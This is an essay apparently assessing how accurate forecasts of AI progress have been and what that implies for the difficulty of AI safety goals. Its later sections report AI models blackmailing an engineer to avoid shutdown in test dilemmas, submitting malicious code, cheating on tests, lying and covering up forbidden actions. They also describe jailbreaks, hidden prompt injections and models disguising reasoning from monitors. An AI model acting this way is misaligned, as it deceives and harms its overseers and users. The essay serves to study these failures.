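Forecasts of similar goals from different periods help separate the two explanations. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem by 1967. In 2016 the median researcher expected that AI would not prove theorems worthy of top journals until 2066. AI was solving important open problems by 2026, so Simon's date was much too early and the 2016 estimate was much too late. Progress had sped up, but forecasters had also become more cautious. Muehlhauser found that researchers remembered the failures of the 1960s and that older researchers warned younger ones against promising too much.

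Forecasts for driving shifted the other way, from too pessimistic in the sceptical argument of 2004 to too optimistic in the promises of 2012 and 2015. So forecasts do not always become more pessimistic with time. In both fields, forecasters overcorrected when they changed how hopeful they were.

Forecasts made at the same time for different goals show that the type of task matters too. According to Levermore, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected too little progress in writing text and code, and too much in games and robotics. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated progress on green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Hydrogen plants and carbon-removal machines have little in common with robots except that they all have to be built and paid for.

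Differences between the forecasters complicate both comparisons. Dostert, Simon, Papert, Minsky, Brin and Urmson were all working on the goal they forecast or leading people who were, and all were too optimistic. Most of the forecasts that were too pessimistic came from onlookers, such as economists and Metaculus users. Coulom is the exception, because he wrote one of the best Go programs and still expected the goal to take longer than it did. So whether forecasters were working on the goal predicts the direction of their error about as well as any feature of the goal does, and the record has too few cases to separate these explanations fully.

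### Did forecasters miss the difficulty or the spending?

People can reach a goal early because it was easier than they thought, or because they put more resources into it than anyone expected. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

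Go is the best example of unexpected effort. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though one from Facebook also used 64 graphics chips. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than the newest. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

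Coulom's ten years may therefore have been a reasonable estimate for the small teams that had been writing Go programs. People who allowed for more effort, or followed the trend, did better. Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated past progress and predicted that programs would be better than any human in four years, which was about a year too soon. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, predicted it would take five years at most.

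But hardware is only part of the explanation. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounts for 49% of the variation in strength among Go programs, much less than in chess. Even that figure may overstate hardware's contribution, because computers and algorithms improved over the same years and their effects are hard to separate. The figure for protein prediction is 87%, but it is based on only five systems.

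Forecasts of spending on language models were far too low. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's range, based on past trends, was 34% to 91%.

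Hadshar then put the tournament's figures for spending and algorithms into Epoch AI's model of when AI will transform the economy. The model's median date moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' figures and to 2052 with the experts'. Slower growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by slower progress in algorithms. Some of the forecasters' pessimism about AI may therefore have come from expecting investment to grow slowly. A forecaster can correctly estimate, or even overestimate, how much progress a given sum will buy and still predict too late a date because companies spend more than expected.

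Cotra's 2020 forecast shows that predicting spending well does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that she came close on both spending and the price of computing. Her largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. That error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference, on a logarithmic scale, between her forecast for effective compute and the outcome. She had based the 30% figure mainly on a single image-recognition task where researchers had already made most of the easy improvements.

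*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* instead places the serious mistake in Cotra's estimate of how much computing power human-level AI would need. The two criticisms are related, because a better algorithm reduces the computing power a goal requires. A forecaster who expects too little progress in algorithms has therefore, in a sense, overestimated the goal's difficulty.

If a goal depends only on effective compute, the extra growth that Cotra did not foresee would cut the wait to a roughly estimated 54% of the predicted time, however much compute the goal needs. In the 2016 survey, the actual wait for publishable theorems was about 20% of the predicted time. Unforeseen growth of that size would therefore explain only part of the error, and the corrected forecast would still be almost three times the actual wait.

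Unforeseen spending explains even less of the surprise over the Riemann hypothesis. By October 2026, anyone following AI knew that companies were spending enormous sums and had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Yet the forecasts from Tao and Metaculus that autumn were still many years too late. The forecasters must have overestimated how hard the Riemann hypothesis was or underestimated what existing models could do with it.

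### Which features predict lateness

The strongest pattern is that developers promise a system too soon when it must avoid rare, serious failures in an open-ended setting. They can learn little about such failures from a working demonstration, so they have few signs of how much work remains. Goals that a computer can easily check have mostly been reached earlier than forecast since about 2014, when developers had enough data and computing power to learn from the checks. Both patterns deserve moderate confidence. The need for physical action is a weaker predictor of lateness by itself, and the cases provide almost no evidence about goals that involve opponents with time to adapt.

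The ten forecasts are far from independent. The four from the 1950s and 1960s came from a small research community with similar computers and similar ideas about programming them. The three about driving concern one technology. Go, protein structure and the Riemann hypothesis all depended on neural networks and rapidly growing computing power, and DeepMind was responsible for two of them. That leaves roughly three independent episodes for testing seven explanations, and driving is the only one in which rare failures clearly had serious consequences.

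## Have estimates for AI safety goals erred in the same direction?

People have recorded too few estimates for AI safety goals to show whether the estimates tend to err in one direction. The best comparison comes from a contest in which the same forecasters predicted scores on three ordinary benchmarks and one related to safety. AI systems scored higher than forecast on the ordinary benchmarks and lower than forecast on the safety one. The two best-known company targets for safety research are not due until 2027. Some other goals look easier now than people once feared, but hardly anyone had predicted when they would be met.

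### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked forecasters on the website Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, so the average payout was about $20 per person for each date on each benchmark.

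| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Label pictures that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The robustness result was inside its interval, which makes that error milder. Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid separately, had no such limit, and the June 2022 MATH score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

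AI stayed ahead of the forecasts on both text benchmarks. The contest's forecasters had expected 52% on MATH by June 2025. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a best score of 69.6% by June 2023, so AI passed the forecast in less than half the expected time. In September 2024 OpenAI reported 94.8% for its o1 model. On MMLU, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023, made a year earlier, was 72.5%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to a reader's comment on Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022).

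Robustness improved much more slowly. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten categories, an attacker may change each colour value in each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes that small are hardly noticeable to people, but can make an ordinary neural network mislabel almost every picture. A system gets credit for a picture only if it still gives the right label after a standard set of attacks has searched for a change that fools it.

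Developers defend against these attacks mainly through adversarial training. For each picture x with label y, they look for the permitted change δ that most increases the network's error L, then adjust the network f to reduce its error on the altered picture. In symbols, they minimise the average over all training pictures of

max L(f(x + δ), y),

where the maximum is over every δ within the limit. They have to repeat the search throughout training, because the most damaging changes are different once the network has learned to resist the old ones.

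The record in June 2022 was still the 66.6% that *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, had reported in March 2021, before the contest opened. The forecasters had expected a gain of almost four percentage points in ten months, but the record did not improve. In February 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Pang and colleagues, reported 70.7%, the first score above the forecast. Counting from August 2021, that took 18 months instead of ten and a half, an error ratio of 1.7.

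By 2024 the best robustness score was about 74%, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Between early 2021 and 2024, the odds that the best system would label an attacked picture correctly rose by a factor of about 1.4, while the odds of solving a MATH problem rose roughly 250-fold. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that robustness rises slowly with more computing power and should level off near 90%. They estimate that people's scores would level off at about the same point, because some attacks alter a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

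Steinhardt found the contest's results somewhat worrying, because they suggested that AI's abilities were improving quickly and its safety slowly. That may be true, but a single benchmark is weak evidence for it. If one of the four benchmarks was going to fall short of its forecast for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the safety one. The outcome also depended heavily on the deadline. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a model Google announced on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, MATH would have fallen short of its forecast too, and by a larger margin than robustness did.

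### Two targets for 2027

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run many copies of it to do most of the remaining work.

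OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed", so four years was a target, not a forecast. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it never received the promised 20%.

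The four years end in July 2027. Nobody has yet solved the problem, and in May 2026 *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) still called the alignment of superintelligent models unsolved. If the deadline passes without a solution, the miss will be weak evidence about whether OpenAI misjudged the difficulty, because the company withdrew much of the effort its estimate depended on. One could instead judge the target by the whole industry's progress, as with Ford's date for self-driving cars. That would include work at Anthropic, where Leike now works and research of the same kind has continued.

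Some of that research resembles the automated researcher OpenAI had planned. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a smaller model, including deception and flattery. Each agent would search the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and check its scores. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, but their methods did worse. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start with did not help.

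That would have been a remarkable result in 2023, but it covers only part of OpenAI's goal. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so that they could tell from a score whether a fix had worked. They contrast these with problems such as supervising an AI system whose work people can't reliably judge. OpenAI's goal included such harder problems.

Anthropic's target concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The estimate was 20 months if "by 2027" means the start of the year, or 32 months if it means the end.

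The work is hard because a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated ones. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

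Researchers then trace how features affect one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to produce "Austin". By April 2025 they had traced only a few of these circuits, mostly by hand. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams looked for it. Several of them found it, some using interpretability tools.

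Amodei's own prediction was later than the company's 2027 goal. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, or by about 2030 to 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He compared this use of interpretability to an MRI scan. Quoting only the 2027 goal would probably make him look more optimistic than he was.

Twenty months later, Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. It had mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*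 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

Anthropic changed partly because the need has become more urgent. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know why.

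The change of plan is some evidence that complete understanding was harder than these teams had hoped, or at least too slow to be useful in time. It doesn't show that Anthropic will miss its goal, because a tool can detect problems without explaining the whole model, and practical work may reach the goal faster. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), prompted by Amodei's essay, argues that interpretability will probably never be a dependable safeguard, though its author used to think otherwise.

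Even at the deadline, it will be hard to tell whether the target has been met, because nobody can know that a tool has found most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. Researchers can get around this by planting a known number of flaws in a model, but a tool that finds planted flaws might miss those that arise on their own.

### Resisting malicious instructions

Language models have their own version of the robustness problem. A user may try to trick a model into helping with something its developer has forbidden, which is called a jailbreak. Or someone may hide instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that an AI agent will follow them.

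Amodei wrote in 2025 that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and that developers can learn of one only by finding it in practice. He hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all of them, but gave no date for that in particular. OpenAI was less hopeful about hidden instructions, which it compared to scams and called "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

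Neither statement has an error ratio, since neither gives a time for full resistance. OpenAI's amounts to a high probability that full resistance is impossible, which events could refute but never confirm. Developers are making progress on partial resistance, which is a different goal. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced compliance with jailbreaks along with the other failures. But attackers can keep trying, and a defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred independent attempts. The chess and Go matches are therefore no guide to a goal like full resistance.

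### Learning to follow instructions

Some safety goals seem to have been easier than expected. The most useful example is training language models to do what people ask. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe a remedy in three steps. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits the rankings. The reward model treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

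1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

For example, if A scores 3 and B scores 1, the probability is 88%. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

The contractors preferred the resulting answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a model that had the extra training but less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

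The method was cheap, and versions of it soon made chatbots useful to millions of people. But when someone asked for offensive text, the trained model produced more of it than GPT-3 did. According to Kutasov and colleagues, human feedback on conversations was enough to align models used mostly for chat, but not once models began to act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. As with self-driving cars, success depends on how wide a range of conditions the goal covers.

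Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor their critics had published a prediction of how much effort the work would take. The impression that the goal was reached early therefore rests on what people had said about the difficulty of human values in general.

### Did anyone expect models to understand human values?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation MIRI, imagined a machine that grants wishes. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine throws her out. A safe wish would have to include everything else the person cares about, which is too much to list.

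GPT-4 does not behave like that machine. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concludes that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than they used to. He does not accuse them of believing that advanced AI would fail to understand people. His claim is that they expected two separate things to be hard:

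- **Specifying values.** Developers need something that can rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, in a form that they can consult and use.
- **Making AI care.** The AI system then has to pursue the outcomes that receive high ratings.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 went most of the way towards the first, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He leaves the second open. As evidence that MIRI expected the first to be hard, he cites Soares's 2016 statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares called a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* a fairly realistic depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

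Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into an AI system's goals, which is very different from getting it into the system's predictions. He pointed out that a programmer could also write a short instruction telling a machine to phone a random stranger and ask what is good. Nobody would think this solved part of the alignment problem, he argued, so an optimist would have to explain what GPT-4 adds.

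Soares replied that choosing something worth aiming for had always been less than a fifth of the problem, and that the rest was getting a powerful system to aim at anything in particular. He also doubted that GPT-4's judgement would be good enough if a superintelligence pursued whatever GPT-4 approved of, because small flaws in that judgement could grow into large differences in the result. Mowshowitz similarly argued that the more powerful a system is, the more precisely its objective has to be specified.

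The one error Bensinger conceded was that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". They underestimated how fast AI's abilities would develop, as many forecasters did when predicting benchmark results. This error may still have mattered for safety, because Barnett suspects that MIRI expected language understanding to come too late to help with alignment.

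Barnett has the better reading of the old texts. Soares did describe extracting preferences as difficult, and much of it is now easy. A later reviewer of the essay on LessWrong thought the change of mind went well beyond MIRI and people in the community had forgotten what they used to believe.

Yudkowsky is right, though, that a model may not act on its own judgement. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is one scenario, and newer Claude models attacked less. The finding also doesn't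 contradict Barnett's clearer version of the claim, published a year after the essay, that language models usually do what their users mean instead of following instructions so literally that they cause harm.

The part of the dispute about superintelligence can't be tested yet. The rest is hard to judge because the MIRI researchers gave no dates or probabilities for specifying human values. Barnett did offer to bet that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. A similar bet made in 2010 would have done more to settle the dispute than the exchange did.

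### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so safety depends on how well good behaviour carries over to situations outside the training. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with three fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, the agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

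They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and averaged its rate of misconduct over the three dilemmas. The amounts are in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
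| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In those examples, a person asks whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI faces no dilemma and takes no action, yet this training worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate was 19%.

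The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of automated tests. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the evaluation. It almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of this material was about blackmail.

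Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test, in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The experiments are better evidence than these scores because they used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, while some later models may have been trained on text about them.

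Close imitation of the test worked worse than Anthropic's researchers expected, and advice worked better. The researchers had published no forecast of either result, so an error ratio can't be calculated. They also warn that their tests can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in other circumstances, and that the methods may stop working on more capable models.

Lindsey was less optimistic seven months later, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training generalized poorly. But Lindsey's team would have had less reason to make the problem a priority in December if Kutasov and colleagues had shown in May that it was nearly solved. Hubinger's view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved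 problem* was also mixed. He called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones.

### Forecasts and aspirations

Only one of these goals had a forecast with a number, a date and a known outcome.

| Goal | Estimate made in advance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 70.4% robustness on CIFAR-10 by June 2022 | Scored forecast | Reached in February 2023, error ratio 1.7 |
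| Solve the core problems of superintelligence alignment by July 2027 | Company target | Not reached, not yet due |
| Reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Company target | Not yet due |
| An "MRI for AI" by 2030–2035 | Personal prediction | Not yet due |
| Full resistance to hidden instructions | Undated judgement that it is unlikely | Not reached |
| Follow instructions in conversation | None with a date | Largely reached |
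| Judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person | Undated judgement that it would be hard | Arguably reached |
| Alignment training that carries over to new situations | None with a date | Partly reached |

That makes one scored forecast, which was too optimistic, and two aspirations. The three goals in the bottom rows seem to have been easier than feared, but researchers have already had some success with them. Any examples of safety goals that proved easier than feared have to come from goals like these, because a goal that nobody has reached can't yet have proved easy.

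## Which record should shape beliefs about how hard AI safety is?

Only one forecast about a safety goal has been scored, so anyone who wants a base rate for AI safety has to take it from other AI goals. Some people use the record of forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s and expect safety to take much longer than optimists think. Others use the record from the last decade and expect solutions sooner than pessimists do. A third group doubts that either record applies, and concludes only that estimates should have wide ranges.

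### The early record as a guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) quotes the Dartmouth proposal to show what happens when people attempt something for the first time. In an older field, veterans could have warned the Dartmouth group that the problem was harder than it looked, but AI had no veterans yet. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are in the same position and should adopt now the pessimism they will predictably reach later.

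Yudkowsky does not think AI goals usually take longer than predicted. He cites AlphaFold, and a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without human games, as signs of how far AI's abilities can exceed people's. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use Go and protein structure in the same way in *The Problem*, and still expect current alignment methods to fail. Yudkowsky treats alignment differently because training corrects a system's false beliefs when its predictions fail, but does not correct a wrong goal if the system behaves well in every training situation.

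He doesn't call alignment impossible either. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. For decades, neural networks used a fragile function inside each artificial neuron, until researchers found that max(x, 0) worked much better. Alignment may have equally simple solutions, but people will need them the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone, because a failure then would leave nobody to try again.

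Evan Hubinger reaches a milder conclusion without relying on Dartmouth. In early 2024 he listed three ways that training could produce a misaligned system and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. He returned to the list almost two years later in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

| Possible cause | Probability in 2024 | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training ever larger models to predict text | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
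| Further training that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company | 20–25% | Hardly tested, because developers had done little of it |

The clearest good news therefore concerned the cause that had worried Hubinger least. He worries most about long tasks because a system that has to succeed in the world over months benefits from gathering money and influence, and from hiding any aims its developers would train away.

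Critics of the Dartmouth comparison can answer that safety research need not fail for the same reasons. The researchers of 1956 had slow computers, little data and programs that barely learned, while safety researchers can run experiments on the systems they worry about, or at least on earlier ones. Expecting to become more pessimistic is also only rational if Dartmouth is typical, and the computer scientists in Michie's survey were much less optimistic than Dartmouth's proposers. Every early project could also try more than once. MIT's vision researchers, for example, missed their summer deadline and carried on for years. History can give us reason to expect unforeseen difficulties, but Yudkowsky needs a separate argument that the first serious failure will be the last. These points don't address Hubinger's case, which depends on which problems researchers have met so far.

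### The recent record as a guide

Jan Leike wrote in the subtitle of his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025, new models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on programming tests and lying to users. This made Leike nervous enough to write an internal Anthropic memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well".

His main evidence is automated auditing. One AI system tries to make the model under test misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges the result. The models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 scored markedly better than those it released in May, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. Models might behave well because they recognise a test, but when Anthropic removed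 training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model became less aware of them and behaved better.

Leike concedes that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He thinks people may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could instead build a human-level automated researcher to do it, as his old team at OpenAI planned, provided they had good reason to trust it. Human experts can check its work because it's in their own field, and if people are capable of aligning a superintelligence, so is a system as good as they are.

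Progress since then has been uneven. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than the model before it. But OpenAI then scrapped the planned GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. This is a setback for the trend toward better alignment, though it is mildly encouraging that the tests caught the problem. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, but argues that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

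The most detailed challenge to Leike's plan is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that even if the AI systems doing the research sabotage nothing, people could still confidently release a dangerous system, because someone has to combine all the research into one judgement of whether the next system is safe. That requires deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about real behaviour, and how far different studies depend on the same assumptions. Experts make systematic errors on such questions, and an AI system that learns from their approval will learn to make the errors they miss.

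Shared assumptions can make it much more likely that every study misses the same danger. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a hidden danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false theory of how models behave, which would make them all miss the danger. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, roughly half a million times higher, even if no individual study contains a mistake of its own.

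Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse among copies of one model. They also expect errors that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Science usually recovers from such errors because later work exposes them, but in alignment they might come to light through a dangerous system already in use.

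Leike suggests asking the models to repeat their most interesting results many times. This would catch chance results, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. His plan is more convincing if people or unrelated models do some of the checking.

Someone can reject his optimism without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the institute's paper, debated Yudkowsky in August 2026. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*.

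### A wide prior with no direction

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a reason to distrust both records. When a research problem breaks into several questions, one of them may be responsible for nearly all the difficulty, so answering the others reveals little about how much work is left. Better audit scores would then be weak evidence that alignment is easy, and failure on one hard question would reveal little about whether the other parts are hard too.

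Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also takes no position on whether AI safety will be easy or hard. In the optimistic scenarios it describes, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. The company warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Observations that are equally likely in two scenarios can't change the odds between them. Good behaviour from today's models is therefore evidence against scenarios in which trouble would already be visible, but hardly any evidence against those in which it comes later.

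But a wide prior needs limits, and those limits need a basis. Cotton-Barratt discusses a power-law distribution as an alternative with no upper limit, and hopes that one could estimate its shape from a broad class of solved problems. That estimate would again depend on the historical record and on which problems are included in it. When a reader asked whether any set of solved problems follows such a distribution, he replied that he wasn't really defending it.

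Ignoring the direction of past errors also wastes information. Goals that a computer can easily check have mostly been met earlier than predicted since about 2014, while systems that had to avoid rare, serious failures have arrived later than their developers promised. If some parts of AI safety resemble one of these groups, we have no reason to give every part the same prior.

### Four parts of the safety problem

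The table compares four safety goals on the features that might separate late goals from early ones. It leaves out physical action because none of the four requires it.

| Goal | Cheap to check | Plentiful data or simulator | Rare failures are costly | Adapting opponent | Vague | Closest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a fixed behavioural test | yes | yes | no | no | no | early |
| Resist attackers who adapt | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no close match |
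| Detect hidden aims | only planted ones | partly | yes | possibly | partly | late |
| Assure a system more capable than its overseers | no | no | yes | possibly | yes | late |

**Passing a fixed test** is where the recent record is most relevant. Leike credits simple additions to training with nearly eliminating blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Hubinger expects success if alignment consists only of training away faults that developers can easily detect. But a fixed test is a narrow goal. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model, partway through its development, on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after later training and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

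**Resisting attackers** is harder to match to a past record because almost none of the famous AI goals involved an opponent with time to adapt. Easy checking may even favour attackers, who can tell at once when a trick works and can use AI to search for more, while a defender can never confirm that no trick remains. Developers can run the same search first, which should help them find many weaknesses. Even so, Gleave said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) that testers could still break the safeguards of leading models within a week.

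Researchers can partly check their methods for **detecting hidden aims** by testing them on planted aims. But training a model against a detector rewards it both for having fewer bad thoughts and for having bad thoughts that the detector misses. Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to avoid this by never rewarding or punishing the reasoning its models write down, so that they have no direct incentive to disguise it. Monitoring that reasoning has become less reliable, he says, partly because models mix it with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Hubinger is more hopeful about looking inside the network. A more capable model can put on a better act during a test, but he sees no fundamental reason why it should also be better at not thinking about the act.

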